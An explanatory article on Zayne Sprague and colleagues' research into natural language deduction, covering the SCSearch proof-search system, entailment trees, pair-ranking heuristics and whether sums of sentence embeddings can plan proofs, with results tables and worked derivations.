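# Zayne Sprague's early work on natural language deduction and proof planning

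## How the 2022 system proves a claim from plain sentences

Natural language deduction is the task of deriving a claim from other statements when the evidence, reasoning and claim are all written in ordinary sentences rather than formal logic. Fact-checking is one possible use. Given statements it may take as true, a system has to determine whether a new claim follows from them and show how. Unlike an answer of only "true" or "false", a written proof gives the user reasoning to inspect, as long as each line follows from the lines before it.

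Zayne Sprague, Kaj Bostrom, Swarat Chaudhuri and Greg Durrett, all at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote three papers on this task in 2022 and 2023. *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (Bostrom, Sprague et al., 2022) presented a search system. Sprague is first author of the other two papers, which build on that system. *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* (Sprague, Bostrom et al., 2022) extended the search to problems with a missing piece of evidence, and *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs* (Sprague, Bostrom et al., 2023) examined whether simple arithmetic on numerical representations of sentences could guide the search.

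All three papers divide proving a claim into planning, which means choosing which sentences to combine next, and deduction, which means writing down what follows from them. A language model that writes a whole proof in one pass does both at once, and it never lays out the other lines of argument it could have pursued. The Texas group suspected that this was one source of unsound proofs, and built systems that handle planning and deduction separately.

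### Proofs as trees

A small example, adapted from one in Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, shows what such a proof looks like. The system receives five sentences:

- Eruptions produce ash clouds.
- Ash blocks sunlight.
- Plants die without sunlight.
- Eruptions emit lava.
- Plants have green leaves.

These are the premises, the sentences given as evidence. The claim to prove, or goal, is that eruptions can cause plants to die. (The papers also call it the hypothesis.) Two steps are enough:

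```
Eruptions can cause plants to die          goal
├── Eruptions block sunlight               new conclusion
│   ├── Eruptions produce ash clouds       premise
│   └── Ash blocks sunlight                premise
└── Plants die without sunlight            premise
```

This is an entailment tree. The premises are its leaves, the goal is its root, and each statement above the leaves follows from the statements directly below it. If every step holds, the goal follows from the premises. The sentences about lava and green leaves are distractors, premises that share words with the goal but aren't used in the proof. "Eruptions block sunlight" isn't in the input, so the system has to write it, unlike earlier work in which a model only had to select and arrange existing sentences.

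Dalvi and colleagues also supplied the data. Their EntailmentBank contains 1,840 trees, each explaining the answer to a multiple-choice science question for schoolchildren. Trained annotators built the trees, spending about 20 minutes on each question. The average tree has 3.2 steps. Half have one or two, and the longest has 17.

EntailmentBank has tasks of increasing difficulty, and two of them matter for the 2022 system. Task 1 supplies only the premises that the proof needs, so it mostly tests whether a system can combine them. Task 2 adds distractors retrieved from the same body of science facts, so it also tests whether the system can find the right premises. In the version that Bostrom and colleagues used, every Task 2 problem has 25 premises.

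The first method for these tasks was end-to-end, with one language model reading all the premises and the goal and then writing the entire tree as a single string of text. Dalvi and colleagues trained T5, a model that maps input text to output text, to do this. On Task 2, 25.6% of its trees matched the reference tree exactly. A manual check of a sample from Task 1 suggested that exact matching was too strict, since people judged 58% of the trees correct while the automatic score gave about 35%. The check also found real reasoning errors. When asked whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model chose the right premises but concluded that a person outside can see the person inside, the opposite of the answer it was supposed to support.

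Dalvi and colleagues suggested that generating one step at a time might help, and several groups took up the idea. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) pairs a model that proposes steps with a second model that scores their validity, and *METGEN* (2022) uses separate modules for different kinds of inference. The Texas system goes further in one respect, by withholding the goal from the model that writes its conclusions.

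### The search, step by step

The system, SCSearch, keeps a queue of sentence pairs. The queue starts with every possible pair of premises, which means ten pairs for the five volcano sentences and 300 for a Task 2 problem. A scoring rule, called the heuristic, scores each pair, and the search takes the pair with the highest score. Suppose it takes "eruptions produce ash clouds" and "ash blocks sunlight".

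That pair goes to the step model, a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters (T5-3b). It takes only the two sentences as input and writes a conclusion from them, such as "eruptions block sunlight". The search discards the conclusion if it has already produced the same sentence. Otherwise, it passes the conclusion to a separate model that checks whether it entails the goal. This checker is a version of DeBERTa, a smaller language model suited to classifying text. The search counts the goal as proved when the checker gives a probability of entailment above 0.81.

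"Eruptions block sunlight" does not entail that plants die, so the search continues. It pairs the new conclusion with every original premise and earlier conclusion, and adds those pairs to the queue. One pair joins "eruptions block sunlight" to "plants die without sunlight". If the heuristic picks that pair, the step model can write a sentence that passes the check, and the chain of pairs behind that sentence is the proof. Without a proof, the search stops when the queue is empty or after 20 steps. The longest tree in EntailmentBank has 17 steps, so 20 would be enough for any of them, but a 17-step proof would leave only three steps that don't contribute to it.

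The goal thus affects which pairs the search tries and when it stops, but never the wording of a conclusion, because the SCSearch step model does not receive the goal as input. The step model can still make mistakes, but it cannot adjust a conclusion to fit the goal. An end-to-end model does receive the goal, and it can write that sentence too early, for example straight after the premise about lava.

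To train the step model, Bostrom and colleagues cut the EntailmentBank training trees into 2,762 single steps. Because this set is small, the full system first trains on about 120,000 further examples made with ParaPattern, a method from *Flexible Generation of Natural Language Deductions* (Bostrom, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) that needs little human labour. ParaPattern searches Wikipedia for sentences with a suitable grammatical form, like "X such as Y", and uses a template to rearrange each one into two premises and a conclusion. A paraphrasing model then rewords the premises so that the step model cannot simply learn the template. These examples teach the step model substitution. For example, from "RSA is a cryptographic system" and "cryptographic systems let people exchange messages securely", it should conclude that RSA lets people exchange messages securely.

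The goal check needed its own training data. Bostrom and colleagues took a general collection of sentence pairs labelled for entailment and added 300 hand-labelled examples, each pairing a conclusion from SCSearch with a goal. They deliberately set a high threshold for accepting a conclusion. In their tests, 95.8% of the conclusions that the checker accepted did entail the goal, but it accepted only 65.7% of the conclusions that did. For example, it did not accept "sugar is soluble in water" as entailing the claim that sugar cubes dissolve in water. Some of the proofs that SCSearch appears to miss are therefore proofs that it found but the checker rejected. The human annotators also agreed only moderately on what counts as entailing the goal without a further step.

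### Choosing the next pair

With 300 pairs in the queue and only 20 steps available, the search depends almost entirely on the heuristic that chooses which pairs to try. A good pair must be compatible, meaning that something follows from the two sentences together. It must also be useful, because many things that follow from the premises have no bearing on the goal. Bostrom and colleagues compared several scoring rules that capture one or both qualities.

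Breadth-first search works through the queue in order, trying every pair of original premises before any pair that includes a new conclusion. The overlap heuristic counts the words that two sentences share, on the assumption that a common term like "ash" lets them combine. A variant also counts words shared with the goal. The repetition heuristic relies on the tendency of step models to copy one of their inputs when the two do not fit together. It scores a pair by the negative of the probability that the step model will repeat the first sentence, so pairs likely to produce a copy go to the back of the queue.

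The learned heuristic is another DeBERTa model. Its positive training examples are pairs of sentences that occur together in an EntailmentBank tree, and its negative examples are the same pairs with one sentence replaced by a random one. The plain version reads only the two candidate sentences, while the goal-oriented version reads them and the goal together in one pass, so it can take into account how all three relate. The full SCSearch system uses the goal-oriented version and the step model that had the extra ParaPattern training.

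The table gives the share of true goals that each version reached, averaged over ten runs.

| Heuristic | Uses the goal | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | no | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| Word overlap | no | 19.4% | 1.8% |
| Word overlap with goal | yes | 31.7% | 26.5% |
| Repetition | no | 19.7% | 0.9% |
| Learned | no | 28.2% | 7.9% |
| Learned with goal | yes | 45.0% | 47.4% |
| Full SCSearch | yes | 48.8% | 52.9% |

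Breadth-first search does fairly well when every premise belongs in the proof, but fails badly when there are distractors, as in Task 2. There it uses up its 20 steps long before it gets through the 300 initial pairs, so it can never build on its own conclusions and can reach only goals that are one step away.

A heuristic trained to recognise compatible sentences barely helps with this, reaching only 7.9%. The same kind of model reaches 47.4% when it can also read the goal. Counting shared words, which requires no training, reaches 26.5% when the count includes the goal, more than three times the trained model's figure without it. A set of 25 sentences about related science topics presumably allows many sensible inferences, and only the goal indicates which are worth a step.

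The extra ParaPattern training adds a few points on each task. Oddly, full SCSearch also does slightly better with distractors than without them, and the paper does not explain why. Some retrieved "distractors" may support a second proof of the goal that the annotators did not use.

### Why a perfect score proves little

A useful system must prove true goals without also "proving" false ones. Bostrom and colleagues therefore gave half of the test problems a false goal, taken from another problem and chosen to share as many words as possible with the original goal. They checked by hand that these false goals did not follow from the premises.

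For comparison, they trained an end-to-end T5-3b model to begin its output with a marker for "true" or "false" and, after a "true", to write the tree. They scored each system by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true goal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. On Task 2, the end-to-end classifier scored 0.95 and SCSearch scored 0.85, so the classifier is the better choice for someone who wants only a verdict.

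The classifier also "proved" 100% of the true goals, against 52.9% for SCSearch, but the two percentages measure different things. A goal counts as proved for SCSearch when a separate model classifies at least one generated sentence as entailing it. The classifier gets credit whenever it outputs the "true" marker for a true goal. It writes the tree only after that marker, and even a nonsensical tree would not lower its score.

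Bostrom and colleagues also tested whether an end-to-end model's confidence in its trees indicates their soundness. They used a version trained only on correct trees and measured its confidence as the average log-probability it assigned to each token (word or piece of a word) of its own output. If the model had learned what a sound proof looks like, it should assign a low probability to a tree for a false goal. On Task 2, this measure separated true goals from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.62, meaning the model was nearly as confident in its proofs of false claims as in its proofs of true ones.

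### Checking the steps by hand

Human judgments provide the most direct evidence about soundness. Bostrom and colleagues randomly sampled 100 steps from each of three systems working on Task 2 problems with true goals, then shuffled the 300 steps. Without knowing which system produced each step, three annotators judged whether its conclusion followed from its premises with minimal outside knowledge. They accepted 82.3% of the steps from full SCSearch and 65.0% of those from the end-to-end model.

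The third system was SCSearch without the ParaPattern training, and 74.0% of its steps were valid. So roughly half of the 17-point gain came with the change of design, and the other half with additional training data. The design also partly accounts for the second half, since a step model can learn from isolated steps, whereas an end-to-end model needs whole trees.

A proof fails if any of its steps fails, so differences in step validity compound over a tree. If each step is valid with probability *v*, a tree of *n* steps is error-free with probability *vⁿ*. When *v* is 82%, a two-step tree has a 67% chance of being error-free and a five-step tree has a 37% chance. When *v* is 65%, the chances are 42% and 12%. Averaging over the tree sizes they observed, Bostrom and colleagues estimated that about 58% of SCSearch's trees contain no error, compared with about 35% of the end-to-end model's.

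These figures are calculated, and the annotators did not grade complete trees. The calculation assumes that errors fall evenly across the depth of a tree, and multiplying the probabilities treats each step as independent. In practice, one bad conclusion can spoil the steps that build on it. Errors would then be concentrated in fewer trees, leaving more trees free of errors at the same step validity, which is why the paper calls its assumption conservative. But this could also raise the end-to-end figure, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

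SCSearch's mistakes follow recognisable patterns. One is indiscriminate unification, where the step model joins two sentences that do not belong together. Given "Earthquake can change the earth's surface" and a clumsy dictionary-style premise, "In a short amount of time is similar to rapidly", it concluded that an earthquake changes the earth's surface rapidly. Neither premise is about how fast earthquakes work, so the conclusion does not follow, though it may well be true. Bostrom and colleagues suggest using a more selective heuristic, or training the step model on mismatched pairs so that it learns to conclude less.

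The other pattern is compounding error. In one search, the step model combined the garbled statement "Offspring will inherit a scar on both knees except not both knees" with a statement that offspring inherit a knee scar from their parents, and concluded that the parents will inherit a scar on both knees. The model rarely mixes up who inherits from whom when its inputs are sound. A reader can trace such a mistake because each conclusion depends on only two sentences, whereas in an end-to-end tree any premise, or the goal, may have influenced any line.

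### The cost of searching

An end-to-end model has to fit all the premises and the whole proof into one pass, which sets a hard limit on the size of problem it can handle. SCSearch has no such limit in principle, but its search can take a long time because each new conclusion can be paired with every premise and earlier conclusion. With 25 premises and one conclusion per pair, there are 300 choices for the first step, 324 for the second and 349 for the third, or about 34 million possible three-step sequences.

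Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that an exhaustive search would take time exponential in the size of the proof. The 20-step limit kept every example in their experiments under five seconds, which was workable for school-science proofs with 25 premises. They write that deeper proofs may require better heuristics.

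## Planning by adding sentence embeddings

The learned heuristic that guides SCSearch is a joint ranker ("early-fusion" in the papers). It reads both premises in a pair together with the goal, so it has to run once for every pair. That is manageable for a problem with 25 premises, which has 300 pairs. A problem with 1,000 premises would need 499,500 runs, and a system that checks claims against an encyclopedia would have far more than 1,000 premises.

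In their 2023 paper, Sprague and colleagues looked for a method that needs less computation. An encoder reads each premise and the goal once and turns each into a list of numbers. To score a pair of premises, the search adds their two lists and compares the total with the list for the goal. A problem with 1,000 premises needs only 1,001 runs of the model at the start. The search still has to score 499,500 pairs, but each score takes only simple arithmetic, which computers do quickly in bulk. The search can also store the numbers for a fixed set of premises and reuse them for other goals. A joint ranker has to start again for each new goal, because the goal is part of its input.

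The search still has to encode each new conclusion, and the time savings were fairly small on problems with about 25 premises. The method is more appealing for larger collections of premises.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The list of numbers is an embedding, and it typically has hundreds or thousands of entries. These work like coordinates, so each sentence becomes an arrow (a vector) in a space with that many dimensions. Training adjusts the encoder so that the vectors of sentences with related meanings point in similar directions.

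Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction. It is the dot product *a·b*, the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine is the dot product.

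Adding two vectors means adding their matching entries. When the two have equal length, the sum points halfway between them. The hope that such sums are meaningful goes back to word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". But critics have called such examples cherry-picked, as Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*.

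### Deductive additivity

Sprague and colleagues wanted sums that carry deductions. Write *E(p)* for the embedding of a sentence *p*, and let *d* be a conclusion that follows from premises *p₁* and *p₂*. An encoder has deductive additivity if

```
cos(E(p₁) + E(p₂), E(d))  >  cos(E(p₁) + E(p₂), E(x))
```

for every statement *x* that does not follow from the two premises.

This condition is hard to meet. The embeddings of "eruptions produce ash clouds" and "ash blocks sunlight" should add up to a vector closer to "eruptions block sunlight" than to "eruptions emit lava". The sum should also be closer to that conclusion than to "eruptions do not block sunlight", which differs from it by little more than a "not", or to "sunlight blocks eruptions", which uses nearly the same words.

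The planning heuristic uses the goal in place of the conclusion. At each step, the search picks the pair whose summed embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the goal's embedding.

The heuristic can fail even if an encoder satisfies the definition, for two reasons. The definition covers a single deduction, but the goal may be several deductions away. The heuristic also ranks different pairs by how close their sums are to the goal, whereas the definition only compares how close different statements are to one pair's sum. A wrong pair can therefore rank first even when the inequality holds for every pair, because its sum can be very close to the goal and even closer to its own conclusion.

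### What the score compares

A short derivation, which is not in the paper, shows what the additive score depends on. Let *a* and *b* be the embeddings of two premises and *g* the embedding of the goal, all with length 1. The dot product of the sum with the goal is *a·g + b·g*. The squared length of the sum is *a·a + b·b + 2a·b*, or *2 + 2a·b*. Dividing the dot product by the length gives

```
cos(a + b, g)  =  (a·g + b·g) / √(2 + 2a·b)
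```

The same formula holds for any two premise vectors of equal length if *a·g*, *b·g* and *a·b* stand for cosines. Equal length is a reasonable approximation. In *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) compared the lengths of sentence vectors from 16 encoders, including SimCSE and an OpenAI Ada model, and found ratios centred on 1 for every encoder.

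The numerator compares each premise with the goal separately. The premises affect each other only through *a·b*, which measures how similar they are, not whether anything follows from them. No term depends on all three sentences at once, so the score cannot capture whether two premises together yield this particular goal, which a joint ranker can do, at least in principle.

Suppose the volcano search has already produced "eruptions block sunlight" and needs one more step to reach "eruptions can cause plants to die". Let *a* be "plants die without sunlight", *b* be "eruptions block sunlight", and *y* be the distractor "eruptions emit lava". With made-up but possible similarities, the scores are:

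| Pair | Similarity of each sentence to the goal | Similarity to each other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* (correct) | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.40 / 1.67 = 0.84 |
| *a* and *y* (wrong) | 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.50 / 1.67 = 0.90 |

The search would try the lava pair first only because the distractor is slightly closer to the goal than the sentence the proof needs, even though nothing useful follows from that pair.

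The denominator grows as the premises become more alike, which lowers the score. This helps when two premises are near-copies, since combining them would achieve nothing. But it can also hurt a correct pair, because premises often combine through a shared term, such as "sunlight" in *a* and *b*, and a shared term tends to raise their similarity. If *a·b* were 0.60 instead of 0.40, the correct pair's score would fall to 0.78. The correct pair would beat the lava pair only if *a·b* were below about 0.22.

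The introduction to the 2023 paper describes the heuristic with a dot product, but the method uses cosine. Unlike cosine, the dot product doesn't divide by the length of the summed vector, so if each sentence's vector has length 1, the best pair is always the two premises that are individually closest to the goal.

### The encoders and their training

The heuristic's performance depends on where the encoder places sentences in vector space, so Sprague and colleagues tried three encoders. All three were trained with contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of related texts closer together and those of other texts farther apart.

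The first encoder is SimCSE (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021). The experiments use the version trained on sentence pairs labelled for entailment. Training moves a sentence's embedding closer to the embedding of a sentence that follows from it and further from the embedding of one that contradicts it. The contradictions serve as hard negatives, or wrong answers that are easily mistaken for the right one. Adding them raised SimCSE's correlation with human ratings of sentence similarity from 84.9 to 86.2, where 100 is a perfect correlation. SimCSE has therefore had some training on entailment from one sentence to another, but none on entailment from the sum of two.

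The second is OpenAI's GPT-3 Ada embedding model, which Sprague and colleagues used without modification. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022) describes OpenAI's general method, which starts from a pre-trained language model and treats neighbouring passages on the internet as related pairs, without labels for which statements follow from others.

For the third, Sprague and colleagues passed the Ada embeddings through three extra layers and trained those layers for deductive additivity. The training data consisted of single steps from EntailmentBank. If *s* is the sum of the premises' embeddings and *d* is the correct conclusion, the loss for one step is

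```
loss  =  −log [ exp(s·E(d)/τ) / Σᵢ exp(s·E(dᵢ)/τ) ]
```

The denominator sums over all the conclusions in the training batch, including the correct one. The fraction behaves like the probability of picking the correct conclusion from the batch, so training lowers the loss by moving *s* towards *d* and away from the rest. The temperature *τ* controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

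Sprague and colleagues kept all the steps of a tree in the same batch so that wrong conclusions would be harder to rule out. In a random batch, a model could rule out most of them by topic alone, since the sum of two premise embeddings about volcanoes is unlikely to lie near a conclusion about magnets. Conclusions from one tree share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so the model has to learn what each pair of premises implies to tell them apart. Larger batches worked better, and each batch held 100 trees, or 200 to 300 steps, which was as many as fit on the GPU.

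Using whole trees has a side effect that the paper does not discuss. In a tree with several steps, the conclusion of one step is a premise of the next. Training treats "Eruptions block sunlight" as a wrong answer for the volcano tree's final step, but it is also one of the two premises whose embeddings are added in that step. The loss therefore pushes the sum away from one of its own premises, even though a premise follows from itself and the definition does not require it to be farther away.

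### Comparing sums with conclusions

The first test took conclusions from EntailmentBank and measured their cosine with three kinds of summed pairs. A correct pair contains both premises that yield the conclusion. A half-correct pair has one of them and a random premise, and a random pair has two random premises. Sprague and colleagues report these averages:

| Encoder | Random pair | Half-correct pair | Correct pair |
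|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Tuned GPT-3 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The ordering is the same for every encoder and on a second dataset about everyday social rules. The scores for correct and random pairs overlap only slightly. When Sprague and colleagues replaced the annotators' conclusions with sentences from the step model, the averages for correct pairs barely changed (0.85, 0.94 and 0.90). To guard against invented content, their search therefore discards a generated conclusion if its embedding is too far from the sum of its premises' embeddings.

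Encoders differ in how widely they spread their vectors, so GPT-3's high score for random pairs is not necessarily a problem. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) embedded the same sentences with three other encoders and found average cosine distances (1 minus the cosine) of about 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, although the three perform comparably in practical use. The meaningful comparison is between kinds of pairs within the same encoder.

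Sprague and colleagues take the separation between correct and random pairs as a sign that deductive additivity "roughly holds". This evidence is indirect. The inequality requires a conclusion to score higher than every statement that does not follow from the premises, but the test did not include statements such as a negated or reversed conclusion. An encoder might distinguish correct from random pairs largely by subject matter.

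Geometry is another reason to be careful with the high averages. By the algebra above, the sum of two unit vectors *a* and *b* has a cosine of √((1 + *a·b*)/2) with each of them, and Gao, Xu and colleagues prove a general version for any number of sentences. If two premises have a similarity of 0.40, a sentence that repeated one of them would score 0.84 against their sum, so a conclusion that scores 0.85 is hardly any closer to the sum than a repeated premise.

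Half-correct pairs are a more serious problem for search. In all three encoders, their average lies a little under two-thirds of the way from the random average to the correct one. Tuning widened GPT-3's gap between half-correct and correct pairs from 0.05 to 0.20, but it also widened the gap between random and correct pairs in about the same proportion.

Half-correct pairs also far outnumber correct ones. If a step combines two of 25 premises, there is one correct pair, but each of its members can also be paired with any of the 23 other premises, giving 46 half-correct pairs. The search takes the highest-scoring pair, so the correct pair has to outscore all 46. If it outscored each one 95% of the time, and the comparisons were independent, it would come first in only about 9% of cases. At 99%, it would come first in about 63%. Real comparisons are not independent, and some half-correct pairs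 may help with another part of the proof, but the difficulty grows with the number of premises. With 1,000 premises, the same step has 1,996 half-correct pairs, and large collections were the reason for using embeddings.

Large collections are a problem for single-vector search more generally. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, for any fixed embedding length, some document collections contain combinations that no query vector can retrieve as its top results. The proof does not identify which kinds of combination will fail, so it does not show that pairs of premises are among them.

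### Additive structure in newer embeddings

Several groups have since measured how closely the sum of embeddings matches the embedding of the combined text, though on simpler tasks than deduction. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025), Nagar, Rawal and colleagues added the vectors of two words and compared the result with the vector of their compound, such as "bookstore". The average cosine similarity was 0.85 for Google's and Mistral's embedding models and 0.61 for OpenAI's, all well above the scores for random pairs of compounds. The older model BERT reached 0.89, but its random pairs scored almost as high. Addition worked equally well for invented compounds like "zoodough", so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

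Guo and colleagues moved from words to sentences, using 2,458 sentences from dialogues with digital assistants, each labeled with three or four concepts such as a location or a film genre. They estimated one vector per concept, then added these vectors to predict the average embedding of sentences with a held-out combination of concepts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a successor to the Ada model of 2022, the cosine similarity between the predicted and real embeddings was 0.78, compared with 0.49 when they shuffled the labels. SBERT, an older sentence encoder, gave almost the same figures, while Llama 2 gave 0.94 and 0.82. The right combination was among the five nearest for between 52% and 59% of predictions, compared with 4% to 5% after shuffling. The sums contain information about the content of sentences, but they often fail to identify the right combination.

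Of these experiments, the one by Bansal and colleagues is the closest to deduction. They had GPT-3.5 fuse pairs of neighbouring sentences from news articles into one, then projected the fused sentence's embedding onto the plane through the embeddings of the two originals. For all 16 encoders, the projection mostly fell between the two original embeddings, where their sum would also lie. But projection removes any part of the vector outside that plane, so the fused sentence's embedding could still be some distance from the sum.

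Fusion is also an easier case for addition than deduction is, because a fused sentence keeps everything in the originals, while a deduction usually drops something. For example, "Eruptions produce ash clouds, and ash blocks sunlight" is a fusion of two premises. The deduction "eruptions block sunlight" leaves out the ash that connects them, but the sum of the premises' embeddings still includes it.

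Negation is harder still. In *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2025) tested whether a description entails a combination of two simpler statements. For "both are true", they averaged the statements' vectors, which gives the same direction as adding them. For "the first is true and the second is not", they subtracted. A classifier trained to separate entailed from contradicted combinations using the resulting vectors had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91 for "and", but only 0.49 to 0.69 for "and not", where 0.5 is chance. This result bears only indirectly on deductive additivity, which never subtracts vectors because the encoder processes any "not" as part of a sentence.

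Moreira and colleagues propose representing each sentence by a subspace, which is a set of directions instead of a single one. "And" then becomes the overlap of two subspaces, and "not" becomes everything at right angles to a subspace. This method scored above 0.90 on both kinds of combination and still allowed fast vector search.

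## What happened when embeddings chose the premises

Sums of embeddings can guide a proof only if they pick out the right pair of premises. Sprague and colleagues tested this by having each heuristic rank pairs, then by using it to guide a whole search. They compared sums from the three encoders (SimCSE, GPT-3 and tuned GPT-3) with the joint ranker from SCSearch and with BM25, a standard search-engine formula from the 1990s.

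BM25 scores a text by the words it shares with a query. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and long texts are marked down so that they don't score higher just by containing more words. The formula needs no training and doesn't account for meaning, so "sunlight" and "daylight" don't match at all. In the 2023 experiments, the goal is the query and each pair of premises is scored as one text. BM25 therefore shows how well a heuristic can do using shared vocabulary alone.

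### Ranking the correct pair

For the ranking test, Sprague and colleagues took single steps from reference trees and mixed the correct pair of premises with random and half-correct pairs. Each heuristic then ranked the pairs. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the correct pair comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all the steps tested. A heuristic that ranks the correct pair first in one case and fourth in another has an MRR of (1 + 0.25)/2, or about 0.63. Dropping from first to second lowers the score far more than dropping from tenth to eleventh, which suits a search that always takes the top pair.

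On EntailmentBank's Task 2, Sprague and colleagues used the heuristics to rank the pairs twice, once for the step's immediate conclusion and once for the tree's final goal. Only the goal is available in a real search. They also tested the heuristics on *Everyday Norms: Why Not*, a set of entailment trees about social rules that the group had built in 2022. It has no distractors, so nearly every pair is somewhat relevant to the goal, and they ranked its pairs only for the immediate conclusion.

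| Heuristic | Task 2, conclusion given | Task 2, goal given | Everyday Norms, conclusion given |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| SimCSE sums | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3 sums | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Tuned GPT-3 sums | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Joint ranker | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.82 |

On Task 2, the best sums score only slightly higher than BM25, and the joint ranker scores far higher than both. SimCSE scores just below BM25 on Task 2 and above it on Everyday Norms (the paper's text states the reverse). Tuning GPT-3 on steps from EntailmentBank did not improve results even on EntailmentBank. Every heuristic, including the joint ranker, loses at least half its score when it must work from the final goal.

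### Completing proofs

In the second experiment, each heuristic guided a full search of up to ten steps, and the step model generated five candidate conclusions at each step.

| Heuristic | EntailmentBank: proved | Average steps | Everyday Norms: proved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 43% | 2.2 | 48% | 5.1 |
| SimCSE sums | 44% | 2.8 | 46% | 2.7 |
| GPT-3 sums | 49% | 2.2 | 41% | 2.2 |
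| Tuned GPT-3 sums | 49% | 2.1 | 46% | 2.5 |
| Joint ranker | 61% | 3.4 | 86% | 9.8 |

With sums of GPT-3 embeddings, the search proved six percentage points more goals than with BM25 on EntailmentBank and seven points fewer on Everyday Norms. The joint ranker beat the sums by 12 points on EntailmentBank and 45 on Everyday Norms. The sums seem to have succeeded mainly on easy problems, since the proofs found with them took only two or three steps, while the reference trees in Everyday Norms average 4.71.

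As in 2022, a version of DeBERTa decided whether a search had succeeded by judging whether a generated sentence entailed the goal. *Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how this kind of check can go wrong. Its system, LEAP, looks several deductions ahead and favours choices that lead to sentences its checker scores highly. The checker can give a high score to a sentence that shares many words with the goal but doesn't prove it, and when a goal was false, the planner sometimes found such a sentence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting these false proofs and training the checker to give them low scores.

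The 2023 experiment used only true goals, so it could not reveal false acceptances of this kind. They probably would not explain the joint ranker's lead, though. BM25 and the sums both steer towards sentences that resemble the goal, so a checker that wrongly accepts sentences for that resemblance should help them at least as much. The joint ranker also performs best in the ranking test, which involves no checker.

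### Spoiled premises

EntailmentBank has few examples of some kinds of reasoning, such as those involving negation, so Sprague and colleagues built a third test, the Single-Step Reasoning Contrast dataset. It covers 14 types of reasoning, including analogy, syllogism and modus tollens ("if A then B; not B; so not A"). For each type, GPT-3.5 wrote ten deductions, each with two premises and a conclusion.

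GPT-3.5 then spoiled the premises by negating them, making them false, giving them the wrong quantifier (such as "some" instead of "all") or replacing them with irrelevant facts. For example, one deduction is that a Granny Smith is a type of fruit, because it is a type of apple and an apple is a type of fruit. In a false version of one premise, the Granny Smith is a type of fish. The heuristic has to rank the original pair above every pair that contains a spoiled premise.

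GPT-3 sums had an overall MRR of 0.85 on this test, slightly better than the joint ranker's 0.83. The average combines lists of candidate pairs with very different lengths, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the other experiments. Negated, false and wrongly quantified premises each give four candidate pairs, because each of the two premises is either original or spoiled. Irrelevant facts give 16, because each premise is either the original or one of three replacements.

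If a heuristic orders *n* pairs at random, the correct pair is equally likely to have any rank, so the expected MRR is

```
(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) / n
```

This is about 0.52 for four pairs and 0.21 for 16.

| Spoiled premise | Pairs | Chance | BM25 | GPT-3 sums | Joint ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | 4 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Wrong quantifier | 4 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
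| False | 4 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant | 16 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Three-quarters of the average therefore comes from lists of four, where even a random order scores above 0.5. The irrelevant facts are the closest match to a proof search, and the joint ranker does better on them. In a list of 16, an MRR of 0.87 means that the correct pair missed first place in roughly 14% to 26% of cases, compared with about 3% to 6% for an MRR of 0.97.

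The joint ranker's uneven results are probably due to its training. The random sentences in its training data helped it learn to reject irrelevant facts but not to detect an added "not".

The sums may do well on negation because they favor pairs that resemble the goal, which has little to do with deduction. For example, when the goal is "The pharmacy is on the same side of the street as the bank", GPT-3 sums rank the pair without a "not" first, the two pairs with one "not" next, and the pair with two last. The goal contains no "not", so resemblance is enough to produce this order. This shortcut should fail when the conclusion is negative, as it often is in modus tollens. GPT-3 sums match or beat the joint ranker on ten of the 14 types, but on modus tollens they score only 0.70 against its 0.83.

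Sprague and colleagues concluded from BM25's overall score of 0.50 that the dataset is not sensitive to word overlap. This is true of the lists of four, because a negated sentence keeps nearly all its words. But BM25 scores 0.81 on the irrelevant facts, so word overlap helps a lot there.

### Is the store closed on Sunday?

One failure in the paper involves a very simple deduction. The goal is "The store is closed", and the correct premises are "If it is Sunday, the store is closed" and "It is Sunday". GPT-3 sums rank this pair tenth out of 16. The table below shows the ranks for all 16 pairs, each combining a premise from the left with one from the top.

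| | It is Sunday | I need to buy groceries | I forgot to bring my reusable bag | I prefer to shop on Saturdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If it is Sunday, the store is closed | **10** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The store is near my house | 4 | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| The store has a sale | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
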